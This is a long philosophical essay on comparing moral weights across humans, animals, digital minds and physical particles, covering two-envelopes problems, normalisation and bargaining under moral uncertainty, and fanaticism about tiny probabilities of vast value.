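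Shiller replied that this requires strange prior beliefs, the ones she holds before having any experiences. For the alien to look better whatever she later feels, she must think that, however valuable human experience is, alien experience is equally likely to be worth twice as much or half as much. If human experience can be worth at most N, alien experience must be able to reach 2N. Her beliefs therefore favoured the alien from the start, and she should have refused the first penny.

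If there is no maximum, she can treat every level alike only by giving each one a probability of zero. Learning something she gave a probability of zero leads to predictable losses for reasons unrelated to the two envelopes. With more ordinary beliefs, her experience can give her a reason not to switch to the alien. If she knows that one kind of experience is worth N and the other N/2, and hers turns out to be worth N, she should stay with the human.

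Another commenter agreed that reasoning from a prior removes the problem, but noted that nobody seems to have tried it. A person would have to ask how good or bad she should have expected conscious experience to be, and then whether her own exceeded that. If her prior was well calibrated, there is a 50% chance that it did. In that case, she would have a reason to give humans more weight relative to animals. The commenter suspected that nobody tries this because the question does not make sense, and that moral weights come down to values with no common unit. The difficulty is at least as great for atoms, since no one has proposed how intense we should expect an hour of human experience to be in a universe where hydrogen might feel something.

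St. Jules's main reply is that no human is in the woman's position. People have experiences before they form theories about them, so they start with a human unit and nobody can exploit them by making them switch. He accepts that an AI might have to think about welfare without any experience of its own, and suggests such an AI should use a method that needs no common unit.

A commenter on his own post replied with a case that does not involve memory loss. Two researchers agree that bed nets are equally likely to be twice as good as deworming or half as good. One then studies bed nets and the other deworming. Each becomes 10% more effective in their own area, but also forms a firm idea of its value and uses that as the unit. Each therefore switches to the other's area and wastes their expertise. Both would have preferred to promise in advance not to switch.

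St. Jules was undecided about such promises. Whichever subject a researcher studied, the promise would later stop her from doing what then seemed best to her. But he saw some force in the idea that she should perhaps take into account the opposing evidence she knows the other subject would have given her, even though she will never see it.

The foundation is like the bed-net expert. It has access to human experience but not to that of atoms, if they have any. Before learning anything about atoms, it could have predicted that a human unit would make them look more valuable. The result of 10¹⁸ humans is therefore weak evidence that physics matters more. That number comes mostly from the probability and weight used in the calculation, and from the choice of which side to treat as known.

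St. Jules suggests another unit for someone who remembers her experiences but does not know whether she is a human or an alien. She can give a stubbed toe she remembers the same value whichever she turns out to be. This works because the memory is hers in either case. He notes that it works less well as the beings become more varied, since not all of them have toes. A person cannot seriously wonder whether she is a hydrogen atom, so she has no remembered experience that could serve as a unit for both herself and the atom.

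### More than one human unit

Human experience may not provide a single unit. St. Jules considers an unpleasant feeling and a preference about how one's life should go. If the feeling is equally likely to matter twice as much as the preference or half as much, then whichever one is used as the unit, the other matters more in expectation. The two-envelopes problem therefore arises even within one person. It can also arise between two pains. St. Jules is unsure how bad some of his own past pains were compared with others, and doubts that there is always a precise answer.

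A commenter added that memories of pain may be inaccurate and that some people may be more intensely conscious than others. If people don't know whether their own consciousness is more or less intense than average, each person who uses their own experience as the unit of value will tend to value everyone else above themselves. A society of altruists who all reasoned this way would make mistakes. St. Jules largely agreed, but replied that measuring value against human experiences is still defensible if one uses several of them.

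His solution is to calculate separately with each human reference point, then combine the results by a method that does not compare their units. He thinks chickens do fairly well on most of these reference points. Suppose that whenever a moral reason applies to humans with a certain strength, there is at least a 50% chance that it applies to chickens with a hundredth of that strength. A chicken's expected weight is then at least 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 of a human's, whichever reference point is the unit.

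He supports this with several considerations. A broken bone might hurt a chicken about as much as it would a person. Pigs learned to press levers in one pattern when a drug made them anxious and in another when it did not. They then did the same when they were anxious for other reasons, which suggests that non-human animals can recognise some of their own states. Some philosophers who base morality on rights or duties also extend it to animals.

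The same method can give the earlier result for atoms. With 1% in place of one half and 10⁻⁶⁰ in place of a hundredth, each atom has an expected weight of at least 10⁻⁶² humans, and the hydrogen has an expected weight of at least 10¹⁸ humans. But the 1% now has to hold for every reference point. Someone might think there is a 1% chance that atoms have unpleasant feelings, a far smaller chance that they have preferences, and no chance that they can reasonably complain about how others treat them. The hydrogen would then outweigh humanity in expectation if the unit is a feeling, but would have no weight if the unit is a reasonable complaint. The foundation would still need a way to decide between these units.

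### Does the unit reach particles?

St. Jules's argument requires the uncertainty about other beings to be factual. In *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*, on Reducing Suffering, Tomasik says he thinks the uncertainty about electrons and protons is partly moral. In his essay on flavours of computation, he calls any way of conceptualising consciousness "a sort of spiritual poetry", which fits his view of panpsychism as an attitude.

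His own concern for physics fits this description. In an essay at Reducing Suffering, he says he began to feel a little empathy for physical systems once he noticed what he had in common with them. A water droplet, like a person, is a collection of molecules that responds to its surroundings. Someone who knew this and felt no empathy for the droplet would not have made a factual mistake.

Introspection cannot settle how much moral weight an electron has. Two people could have the same migraine and know the same physics, yet one could give an electron a weight of 10⁻⁶⁰ and the other a weight of zero. Both can give a human a weight of 1, but someone torn between their views still would not know whether a migraine matters equally on each. The first may think pain matters because it is a complex form of something found everywhere, and the second because it involves something found only in brains.

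Shiller thinks that different moral theories can share a unit if they value the same thing for the same reasons. He imagines a theory called hedonism+, which values pleasure and pain as hedonism does but also values personal autonomy. Pain can be the common unit, and the value of autonomy follows from how much pain a hedonist+ would accept for more of it. A theory that kept the ordinary reasons for caring about pain and added a tiny value for each atom could use the same unit. Tomasik's view is harder to fit, because he cares about particles for what they have in common with minds, and those shared features may also be part of why he cares about minds.

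Someone who thinks consciousness is a real property that things have to a definite degree can better justify using the human unit, because she can calculate in that unit without comparing moralities. The objections about priors still apply to her, but her uncertainty is about a question of fact.

But many people are unsure whether consciousness is a property of this kind. Realists hold that experiences have private qualities that are hard to put into words, while illusionists hold that experiences only seem to have them. Illusionists can still care about pain, but they may think its badness lies in the brain states that make people believe in those qualities, or in the beliefs themselves. St. Jules thinks one could perhaps give pain the same value under both views. He is much less confident of this than of the comparison with animals, because realists and illusionists may be valuing different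 things, and he warns that two-envelopes problems could return.

Uncertainty about atoms is often uncertainty between realist and illusionist theories. Russellian panpsychism, a realist theory, is one of the main reasons to think that an electron might feel something. On an illusionist theory, an electron almost certainly lacks what matters, since it has no beliefs about its experiences. A person who gives 1% to Russellian panpsychism and 99% to illusionism cannot assume that a human is worth 1 under both. If pain mattered a million times more under illusionism, her expected total for hydrogen would stay at 10¹⁸ units, while humanity's would rise from 10¹⁰ to about 10¹⁶. Hydrogen's total would still be larger, but by a factor of about 100 rather than 100 million.

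A comment on the LessWrong copy of *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* asks only that any such valuation across possible worlds be explicit and, if possible, justified. Setting a human's moral weight at 1 makes the valuation explicit. For chickens, St. Jules and Shiller also give a fairly good justification, because humans and chickens share much of their anatomy, behaviour and evolutionary history.

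Little of that justification applies to atoms. The Moral Weight Project estimates welfare from behaviour and physiology, and Shiller warns against trusting its results for species very distant from humans. Play, for example, may be better evidence of welfare in a chicken than in a fruit fly. He would not endorse simply extending the method to non-biological systems, such as the gas or the computer running the simulated people. The foundation can use the human unit to state the weight of a collision, but not to estimate it.

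## How can one decide when no common unit exists?

Two moral views can both imply that saving two similar people is twice as good as saving one without sharing a unit of value. MacAskill and colleagues show this with a drug that gives a person nine more years of life. A utilitarian values those years at 9 whoever gets them. A prioritarian, who gives more weight to people whose lives have contained less, might value a life at the square root of its length, so the drug adds √25 − √16 = 1 for a 16-year-old but only √73 − √64 ≈ 0.54 for a 64-year-old. One prioritarian unit equals 9 utilitarian units if the drug has the same value on both views for the 16-year-old, but about 16.5 if it has the same value for the 64-year-old. There is no reason within either view to prefer one of these rates.

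Suppose the foundation is in the same position, undecided between two views. On the "matter view", the 10³⁰ collisions outweigh the thousand improved hours by ten billion to one. On the "mind view", the hours outweigh the collisions by the same ratio. An improved hour cannot serve as the unit, because the two views value it for different reasons. Let p be the probability that the foundation assigns to the matter view.

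### Rescaling the views by a rule

Normalisation rescales each view's scores by a rule so that one can add them across views. The zero-one rule gives each view's best option a score of 1 and its worst a score of 0. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed a version of it for moral uncertainty. Variance normalisation instead gives every view's scores the same variance, the average squared distance from their mean. To apply it, one subtracts the mean from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation, the square root of the variance.

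With only two purchases available, under the zero-one rule cooling the gas scores 1 on the matter view and 0 on the mind view, and helping the simulated people scores the opposite. If p is the probability that the matter view is correct, the expected values are p for cooling and 1 − p for helping. Under variance normalisation, the better purchase on each view scores +1 and the other scores −1, because two scores always lie one standard deviation either side of their mean. Cooling then has an expected value of 2p − 1 and helping has 1 − 2p.

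Both rules favour cooling the gas if p is above 50% and helping the people if it is below. The ratio of ten billion to one no longer affects the answer, which would be the same with a ratio of two to one. Tomasik got a similar result for his two elephants and one human. He scored the outcome where all three are hurt at 0 and the one where none is hurt at 1. With even odds between his two ways of weighting animals, each button had an expected value of ½, so there was no longer a reason to switch.

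Both rules ignore the stakes, which can look like a mistake. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) describes someone who is 60% sure that eating meat is fine and 40% sure that it is as bad as cannibalism, and who only slightly prefers the taste of meat. It seems that she should avoid meat, but under both rules she should eat it if her only options are eating it and avoiding it. MacAskill and colleagues defend such rules only for views that cannot be compared, where there is no fact about which view has more at stake. That defence fails if the foundation can make even a rough comparison, because the rules would ignore it.

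A third option can change the result. Suppose the foundation could also heat the gas and cause nine times as many collisions as cooling would prevent. On the mind view, heating and cooling both score practically 0. If p is 80%, the zero-one rule gives these scores:

| Purchase | Matter view, two options | Matter view, three options | Mind view | Expected value, two options | Expected value, three options |
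|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling the gas | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Helping the people | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| Heating the gas | – | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

The foundation would never heat the gas, since helping the people is better on both views. Yet adding heating as an option switches the recommendation from cooling the gas to helping the people. Heating is so bad on the matter view that the gap between cooling and helping shrinks to a tenth of that view's scale. The recommendation is now to cool the gas only if p is above about 91%, and variance normalisation gives almost the same threshold.

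Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest fixing this by normalising only over options that no other option beats on every view. This excludes heating and restores the 50% threshold, but it does not solve the problem in general. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, any normalisation that is immune to irrelevant alternatives must let a single view dictate the choice or sometimes select one option when every view prefers another.

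Variance normalisation also depends on how one counts options. If the foundation had two equally bad ways of heating the gas, the threshold for cooling would rise from 90.5% to 91.7%. MacAskill and colleagues solve this by giving each option a size, so that splitting an option in two divides its size between the parts. The foundation would then have to decide how large each option is.

The zero-one rule and variance normalisation both aim to give equally probable views an equal say. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, argue that variance normalisation does this better. They imagine Sophie, who is 99% sure of a utilitarianism on which the worst possible outcome is ten billion lives of agony, and 1% sure of an absolutist view on which lying is always wrong. A murderer comes to her door, and a lie would save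 her family. Applied across all possible choices, the zero-one rule makes the lie as bad on the absolutist view as ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one. Under that rule she should therefore not lie, even if she were only 0.000001% sure of the absolutist view. Variance normalisation gives the absolutist view a narrower range, because that view puts almost all options at one extreme or the other.

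They also offer a geometric argument. A view that scores all options alike has no influence on a decision, so one can measure a view's influence by the distance between its scores and the nearest uniform set of scores. With ordinary straight-line distance, views have equal influence when they have equal variance. But if one measures distance by the largest difference on any single option, the same argument supports the zero-one rule. The three philosophers think straight-line distance is more natural but accept that it is not obviously correct.

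### All the choices there could be

The foundation can normalise over only the options it currently faces (a narrow method) or over every choice it might face (a broad method). Narrow methods can produce cyclic preferences. Suppose the foundation could also protect insects, and it divides its confidence equally between three views. The first ranks the people highest, then the gas, then the insects. The second ranks the gas highest, then the insects, then the people. The third ranks the insects highest, then the people, then the gas. If the foundation compares two purchases at a time, it prefers the people to the gas, the gas to the insects, and the insects to the people, each time with two thirds of its confidence.

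Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prove that every narrow method of this kind can produce such cycles, and they prefer broad methods. But in *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer narrow methods, partly because people can use them. Broad methods require knowing where an option ranks among all possible options, which hardly anyone knows. MacAskill and Ord co-wrote both works, so the rule's main defenders have not settled on one version.

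A broad method takes the size of the stakes into account again, but with an odd result. The more physical processes anyone could ever help, the less this cloud of gas counts. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the most anyone could ever do is prevent 10⁶⁰ collisions or improve 10⁴⁰ hours, and that doing nothing scores 0. Cooling the gas then achieves 10⁻³⁰ of what is possible on the matter view, and helping the people achieves 10⁻³⁷ of what is possible on the mind view. By this method, the foundation should cool the gas unless p is tiny. But if it learned that a future civilisation could prevent 10⁸⁰ collisions, cooling this gas would achieve only 10⁻⁵⁰ of what is possible, and the foundation should help the people instead.

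Tomasik raises a related objection about egoism. Suppose someone is unsure whether only her own welfare matters or the welfare of all animals on Earth does. She can raise her own welfare by a tenth of its possible range far more easily than she can do the same for all animals, so the zero-one rule would probably favour acting selfishly. The rule tends to favour views on which fewer things matter, and Tomasik rejects it as a general solution.

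The broad zero-one rule also needs a best and a worst possible option to set at 1 and 0, and a view may have neither if value adds up without limit. Variance normalisation can still work if the extreme possibilities become improbable fast enough, but nobody knows whether they do when the possibilities include rebuilding stars.

### A parliament of views

Tomasik prefers a moral parliament to averaging. In this imagined parliament, each view sends delegates, who bargain with one another and have influence according to their view's probability. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the idea (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, journal version, 2024).

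In his Reducing Suffering essay on physics, Tomasik gives an example of how he might divide his attention, work and donations:

| Cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Clearly important suffering, such as that of higher animals, especially in nature | 10% |
| Insects and other creatures whose sentience is less certain but whose numbers are vast | 25% |
| Digital minds that may exist in the far future | 40% |
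| The most speculative cases, including fundamental physics | 25% |

Under this split, the last group gets no more than a quarter however many particles there are, so Tomasik can take physics seriously without devoting his life to neutrinos. That quarter goes to thinking about physics, including writing the essay, rather than to cooling gases.

Tomasik says only that the shares seem plausible. They cannot just be his probabilities for rival moral views, because the groups also differ on questions of fact, such as whether insects are sentient and whether digital minds will exist. Tomasik himself advises averaging over factual uncertainty instead of bargaining over it. Following that advice would mean first estimating what a donation achieves for each group under each moral view, then bargaining between the views, which might produce very different shares.

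*Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) explores a simpler rule that gives each view resources in proportion to one's confidence in it. If p is 25%, a quarter of the foundation's money goes to the gas. The stakes don't affect the split here either. The gas gets its quarter whether, on the matter view, the collisions count for twice as much as the improved hours or ten billion times as much. But the rule assumes the proportional split, which one might have hoped to justify.

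Greaves and Cotton-Barratt derive a split from bargaining theory instead. They adapt a solution by the mathematician John Nash and select the option with the highest value of

(gain on the matter view)ᵖ × (gain on the mind view)¹⁻ᵖ,

where one measures each gain from a "disagreement point", the result if the delegates fail to agree. The rule needs no common unit. If someone multiplies every number in the matter view by 1,000, the product rises by the same factor for every option, and the ranking stays as it was.

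Suppose each view would get its worst available result if they failed to agree. If a share λ of the money goes to the gas, the product is proportional to λᵖ × (1 − λ)¹⁻ᵖ, which is highest when λ equals p. With p at 25%, spending a quarter on the gas gives a product of about 0.57, while an even split gives 0.50. Plant's proportional rule therefore follows from the bargain in this simple case.

This result depends on the disagreement point. Suppose that, without a deal, the foundation would go on giving all its money to the simulated people. Any money for the gas would then be a loss on the mind view, so the delegates could not agree on any change, even if p were 99%. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find no uniquely compelling way to choose the disagreement point. The foundation no longer has to choose a unit, but it does have to choose a disagreement point, which can determine the result just as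 completely.

### Trades, and policies that cannot be split

Bargaining has more to offer when there are several decisions to make. Suppose the foundation must also choose a site for the simulated people's computer. A warm site is cheaper and would pay for 50 more improved hours, while a cold site would prevent 20 × 10³⁰ collisions. The foundation now has four packages to choose from:

| Money goes to | Site | Improved hours | Collisions prevented |
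|---|---|---|---|
| The people | Warm | 1,050 | 0 |
| The people | Cold | 1,000 | 20 × 10³⁰ |
| The gas | Warm | 50 | 1 × 10³⁰ |
| The gas | Cold | 0 | 21 × 10³⁰ |

The delegates can trade by giving the people the money and sending the computer to the cold site, which secures about 95% of what is possible on each view. If failing to agree would mean no improved hours and no collisions prevented, Nash's rule selects this package whenever p is between about 5% and 95%. Each delegate then decides the question that matters most to them, without anyone comparing an hour with a collision.

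However, if the foundation settles the two questions separately with p at 50%, it splits each one evenly and achieves only half of what is possible on each view. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider this a serious objection. The result depends on how many decisions one bundles, and nobody can bundle every decision of a lifetime.

Some decisions also cannot be split. Suppose the foundation must accept or refuse a new computer that would improve the lives of many simulated people but would also heat its surroundings and cause 10³⁰ more collisions. If this is the only decision, Nash's rule recommends a lottery in which the foundation refuses with probability p. The rule also treats a weighted coin toss for the whole budget as exactly as good as dividing the budget. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who like to divide their donations would be as happy to toss a coin.

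Tomasik would look for a compromise in which each side keeps what it considers most important and gives way on the rest. The foundation might accept the computer but put it somewhere cold, or accept it and fund research on physics. Tomasik's most extreme example divides time between the two sides. If false-vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would destroy everything in its path, turned out to reduce the suffering in physics, a civilisation could wait until it was about to end anyway and then trigger the decay. The minds would already have lived, and there would be less suffering in physics for the much longer period afterwards. He does not propose this and says that vacuum decay seems a very bad idea.

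Compromises like these are possible only when the delegates have something to trade. If the foundation faced a single irreversible choice between digital computations and physical processes, the parliament could decide only by using the lottery.

In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining to be worse than expected value with a suitable normalisation. In the 2024 version of their paper, they leave open which is better. A parliament seems most useful to someone like Tomasik, who can divide his resources among many projects and change the shares as he learns more.

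### Valuing both

Instead of dividing its confidence between two views, the foundation could adopt one view on which minds and matter both have value. An example of this value pluralism is Tomasik's formula for a brain of size s, from the Reducing Suffering essay on brain size:

V(s) = f(s) + w,

where f(s) depends on size and w is the fixed amount for a whole organism. He compares this to the compromise that gave American states seats by population in one chamber of Congress and equal numbers in the other. He might choose w so that one human's suffering counts as much as similar suffering in thousands of insects.

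Uncertainty about w brings back the two-envelopes reversal, which can change the choice of whom to help. Suppose someone can help either one animal with a large brain (f(s) = 500) or five animals with small brains (f(s) = 10 each), and she thinks w is equally likely to be 1 or 1,000.

| | w = 1 | w = 1,000 | Average | Average after dividing by w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large brain | 501 | 1,500 | 1,000.5 | 251.25 |
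| Five small brains | 55 | 5,050 | 2,552.5 | 30.025 |

She should help the five small animals if she averages the original formula, but the one large animal if she first divides it by w. The formula doesn't determine which average is right.

The formula also needs a limit on what counts as a whole. If each atom received the same w as a person, atoms would outweigh people by sheer number. Tomasik sees a milder version of this problem, since a large w would make an insect and a bacterium almost equally valuable. He finds it more plausible that value rises with size at every scale, but less than proportionally.

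A pluralist foundation could value its purchases at H + rC, where H is the number of improved hours, C is the number of collisions prevented and r is the exchange rate. If the foundation settles on any r above the break-even rate of 10⁻²⁷, all the money should go to the gas. A foundation that values both things may therefore fund only one, whereas a parliament would usually give something to both. Valuing both also gives the foundation no way to choose r. If values are attitudes, as Tomasik thinks, choosing r may be all that anyone can do, but the foundation has almost no intuitions about what the number should be.

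### Acting on the most probable view

The foundation could also ignore every view except the most probable one. The philosophers Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman have defended this rule, known as "my favourite theory". It needs no common unit, no disagreement point and no list of possible options. Under this rule, someone who is fairly sure that atoms have no moral weight can ignore the gas.

With only two views and two purchases, the rule gives the same answer as narrow normalisation. With more options, its answer still doesn't depend on the stakes. A foundation that gave the mind view 51% would choose the warm site for the computer and gain 50 improved hours, even though the cold site would prevent 20 × 10³⁰ collisions.

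Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that the rule also depends on how one divides up the views. Suppose the foundation gives the mind view 60% and the matter view 40%, and so helps the people. It then notices that the mind view has three versions, which differ in how they compare large minds with small ones, and gives each 20%. The matter view is now the most probable single view, so under the rule the foundation should cool the gas, though it is still 60% sure that the people matter more. Nash's rule avoids this problem when the versions value the options at hand in the same way, because their exponents still add up to 60%.

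### Refusing to rank the options

Some philosophers think that value usually cannot be compared across moral views. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord quote John Broome, who concludes that expected value theory is "rarely able to help with uncertainty about value". If he is right, the foundation might accept that the two purchases are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. One extra improved hour would then not be enough to make helping the people better, as it would be if the purchases were equally good.

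The foundation can still rule out some options. It should not heat the gas, because on both views that is worse than helping the people. It should also prefer the trade involving the computer's site to an even split on both questions, because the trade improves more hours and prevents more collisions. But incomparability gives no guidance on choosing between the trade and either extreme package.

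Treating both purchases as permissible is also risky when choices come one after another. The foundation could give up 1,000 improved hours to cool the gas, then later give up cooling the gas for 900 improved hours. Each exchange is between incomparable options, so each seems permissible, but the foundation has lost 100 improved hours and prevented no collisions. It can avoid this loss by refusing any exchange that leaves it worse off on both views than an option it has already given up. However, this policy gives it no reason to start with the people rather than the gas.

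## Should a tiny chance of enormous value decide the matter?

The foundation might measure everything in units of human experience and give atoms so little weight that humanity today outweighs all the hydrogen in the observable universe. Tomasik calculates in his essay on physics at Reducing Suffering that physics could still matter more in the long run.

### After the last computation

Tomasik first favours minds by assuming that computation continues for 10²⁰⁰ years, the longest estimate of how long protons and neutrons take to decay. It will probably become impossible sooner, before the last black holes evaporate. Empty space will still contain energy after 10²⁰⁰ years, about 10⁻⁹ joules per cubic metre. Physicists often describe this energy in terms of "virtual" particles that briefly appear and vanish, and Tomasik presumes that these have some moral weight if ordinary particles do. He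 counts them until a random fluctuation is likely to have produced a new big bang, in about T = 10^(10^(10⁵⁶)) years.

10²⁰⁰ has 200 zeros and T has 10^(10⁵⁶), so dividing T by 10²⁰⁰ removes too few zeros to make a noticeable difference. Suppose that 10¹⁰⁰ people are alive in every year of the computing era, for a total of 10³⁰⁰ years of human life. Their lives count for more in total than a single cubic metre of vacuum only if a year of that vacuum counts for less than 10³⁰⁰/T of a year of human life. That fraction is smaller than any positive weight a person could write out as a decimal.

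Someone who thinks consciousness is either present or absent can reach the same result by using a probability instead of a weight. Tomasik says that even if a pair of virtual particles had only a 10^(−10^(10⁵⁵)) chance of being conscious, multiplying that chance by T would still give a number practically as large as T.

Stopping at the new big bang is conservative, since the old universe may continue after it, perhaps forever. Tomasik also tries counting universes as they multiply. If every existing universe produces a new one after each quiet period, the ratio of big bangs to quiet periods goes 1/1, 2/3, 4/7, 8/15 and so on, approaching one half. There are then about two quiet periods of T years for every computing era, so the comparison hardly changes. He warns that the answer might depend on the order of counting.

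A large total matters to the foundation only if someone can change it. Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, argue that nothing we do now can affect what random fluctuations produce after the universe has run down. They allow one exception, an action that destroys space-time as we know it, such as triggering the decay of a false vacuum. Tomasik relies on that exception. One could object that if fluctuations continue long enough, they will produce a superintelligence that does whatever our descendants might have done. Tomasik answers that our descendants would act astronomically earlier, and that if there were two ways to change physics permanently, whoever acted first would choose between them.

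He doubts they would choose well, since many people might be glad to make physics larger and livelier even if that increased suffering. With T years at stake, the chances of making things better and worse would have to be absurdly close to equal to cancel out.

### Does anything happen in empty space?

The calculation assumes that the vacuum keeps fluctuating. Boddy, Carroll and Pollack (2014), in *De Sitter Space Without Dynamical Quantum Fluctuations*, argued that it may not. De Sitter space is an empty universe whose expansion is driven by constant vacuum energy, and our universe seems to be approaching something like it. Because de Sitter space has a temperature, physicists had generally assumed that it would fluctuate forever, as a warm gas does.

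In *Why Boltzmann Brains Don't Fluctuate Into Existence From the De Sitter Vacuum* (2015), Boddy, Carroll and Pollack distinguish several things that physicists call fluctuations. The molecules in a box of gas keep moving even when the temperature and pressure are steady, so occasionally they really do fall into an unusual arrangement. A quantum system in its lowest energy state, by contrast, does not change over time. If someone repeatedly measured a particle's position, resetting the system each time, the results would vary, but the variation comes from the measurements. Measuring requires a device that has not yet reached equilibrium with its surroundings, and an empty universe contains no such devices. The researchers call talk of fluctuations in an unchanging vacuum "just a poetic way" of marking how quantum behaviour differs from classical behaviour.

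On this account, any remaining disturbances in a region of space soon pass beyond its horizon, from which nothing can return, and after that nothing happens in the region. If moral weight belongs to events, as the argument from the speed of atoms assumed, T years of this state have no moral weight. But if it belongs to energy that exists over time, the proposal changes nothing, because the vacuum keeps its energy. Tomasik is unsure whether the proposal removes the moral importance of the vacuum. He thinks physics could still dominate without the vacuum, since ordinary matter outnumbers minds and will probably keep changing for astronomically longer than anyone can compute, but he admits that the case is then "less of a slam dunk".

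One of the proposal's two large conditions is that Everett's many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is correct. On this interpretation, the quantum state completely describes the world, and an event happens only when that state splits into separate branches. Another interpretation might give a different answer, although *The Bohmian Approach to the Problems of Cosmological Quantum Fluctuations* (2015) also concludes that fluctuations do not produce brains in natural models, using a theory in which particles always have definite positions.

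The other condition is that the universe has infinitely many independent quantum states. With a finite number, disturbances cannot escape for good, and the universe eventually returns close to earlier states. Physicists have not settled whether the number is finite. *Matrix Multiverses Meet Multiple Mythologies* (2026) defends a finite number and accepts that this raises the problem of recurrences again. So Tomasik's ratio could be off by nearly a factor of T, depending on a disputed point about quantum gravity.

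Vacuum decay could also end the quiet era early. *Can the Higgs Boson Save Us* (2013) investigates whether the field that gives particles their mass could make our vacuum unstable enough to decay before many strange fluctuations occur. If it did, our vacuum would not last for T years, though whatever replaced it might also have some moral weight.

### Brains made by chance

If the vacuum does fluctuate forever, it will sometimes produce a working brain with false memories, called a Boltzmann brain, which then dissolves. In *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, Carroll (2017) estimated how often this happens. A brain needs at least 6 × 10²³ protons and neutrons, and making one from the extremely cold radiation of de Sitter space lowers entropy by about 10⁶⁶ units. The rate is therefore about e^(−10⁶⁶), which is so small that it makes no practical difference whether the rate is per second or per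 billion years. Over the current age of our universe, the expected number of such brains is practically zero. In a universe that lasts e^(10¹²²) seconds, there are about e^(10¹²²) of them, compared with at most 10¹²⁴ ordinary observers on Carroll's generous estimate.

Boltzmann brains are minds, so the vacuum could dominate even for someone who gives particles no weight. Tomasik notes that such brains would vastly outnumber all the moments of experience that intelligent beings could deliberately create. But for someone who gives even slight weight to other vacuum events, those events would matter far more, because Boltzmann brains are so rare by comparison.

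The brains also give a reason to doubt the cosmology behind the calculation. If that cosmology is correct, nearly everyone who remembers learning physics is a chance arrangement of matter whose memories are unreliable. A person who believed the theory would have no good reason to trust the observations that led her to believe it. Carroll calls such theories cognitively unstable because they cannot be both true and justifiably believed, but he doesn't claim that the data rule them out.

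Others disagree that this is a reason to reject a theory. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) argues that the problem arises in any universe for someone who has no prior reason to expect order. It adds that, with a suitable prior, even observers who know their universe is full of Boltzmann brains will regard themselves as ordinary. Tomasik at first thought the brains showed that this picture of physics was probably wrong. He changed his mind in 2015 after adopting anthropic decision theory, an approach to reasoning about one's place among similar observers in which vast numbers of Boltzmann brains pose no problem.

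There might also be far less physics around us than there seems to be. Tomasik thinks it reasonably likely that we live in a simulation, and a simulator with limited computing power would probably simulate minds in detail but fill in atoms only where someone looks closely. But the simulator's own universe would presumably contain plenty of physics, and we might influence it if our choices resemble those of its inhabitants or if they read our arguments. A simulation would also be unlikely to have room for the vast numbers of future digital minds that compete with physics for the foundation's concern, so Tomasik can't tell whether the possibility of a simulation weakens the case for physics or the case for digital minds more.

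Each of these replies can lower the probability that the vacuum matters for T years, but none lowers it to zero. Even if the foundation gives only a one-in-10¹⁰⁰ chance that the vacuum is busy, has some moral weight, and could be improved by somebody, the expected value is still practically as large as before. To avoid the conclusion, the foundation has to question whether such a small chance should count in this way.

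### One whale against humanity

The same kind of bet can favour large brains. In one hypothetical case, a person's weight is fixed at 1 and a whale has twice as many neurons as a person, a figure chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

| How weight grows with the number of neurons, n | Weight of the whale |
|---|---|
| In proportion to n | 2 people |
| In proportion to n² | 4 people |
| In proportion to n³⁴ | 17 billion people |
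| In proportion to 2ⁿ | About 10 to the power 26 billion people |

Under the squaring rule, a mind would need about 100,000 times as many neurons as a person to outweigh humanity, so this whale does not. Under the exponential rule, the whale outweighs humanity by such an enormous margin that even a one-in-a-billion chance that this rule is correct would let it outweigh ten billion people in expectation. An animal would need only 64 more neurons than a person to outweigh them at those odds.

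Counting overlapping groups of neurons separately is one way to get exponential growth, since n neurons have 2ⁿ subsets, although most of these are not plausible minds. In *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights*, St. Jules is fairly confident that a brain with one neuron left out is conscious, just as the whole brain is. If this smaller system counts separately, so does the brain without some other neuron, or without a single electron.

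St. Jules doesn't think we should add these systems up as if they were separate individuals. He also thinks the functions that seem to matter occur late in the brain's processing, after it has combined and interpreted much information, so few parts of a brain are likely to perform them independently. Under the ways of counting he finds more reasonable, he expects the number of conscious subsystems to grow at most roughly in proportion to the number of neurons.

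That makes exponential growth less likely but doesn't rule it out, and he concedes that the human unit would still apply here. Someone who counts the subsystems separately values each one for the same reasons as someone who doesn't. His final reason for rejecting the result is that it would be "far too fanatical" to put whales or humans first because of a tiny probability. This is an objection to the decision rule, and it applies equally to a tiny probability that the vacuum matters.

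### The case for and against fanaticism

In decision theory, fanaticism is the view that for any guaranteed good outcome, and any probability above zero, some prize is so large that having that probability of winning it is better than the guarantee. Anyone who maximises expected value and thinks value has no upper limit must accept this view.

Tomasik objects that Pascalian wagers are easy to invent and that a small change in assumptions can replace one with another. He quotes an example from an April Fools' Day post by Arvan (2018). If matter suffers as the universe runs down, there might be 10²⁵⁰⁰ years of misery, but a later fluctuation might create a singularity with an instant of infinite happiness, which would outweigh all that misery. Tomasik finds no reason to think a singularity would be happy, but someone who bases decisions on tiny probabilities of enormous value cannot dismiss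 the possibility just because it is unlikely.

He advises keeping track of how much one does not know and how far one's views may change. This is sensible, but competing wagers don't cancel just because there are many of them. The one with the largest product of probability and value still dominates the sum. Tomasik takes the panpsychist wager more seriously than most because it now follows from his other beliefs about minds and physics, and no longer looks like one random possibility among many.

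Sandberg and Manheim question one of the usual reasons for maximising expected value, which is that results average out over many bets. A person might prefer $100 for certain to a 60% chance of $200, but the gamble becomes more attractive if she expects many such choices, because her average winnings will probably be close to $120. The laws of physics either permit some enormous value or they don't, so nobody can repeat that bet and rely on the average.

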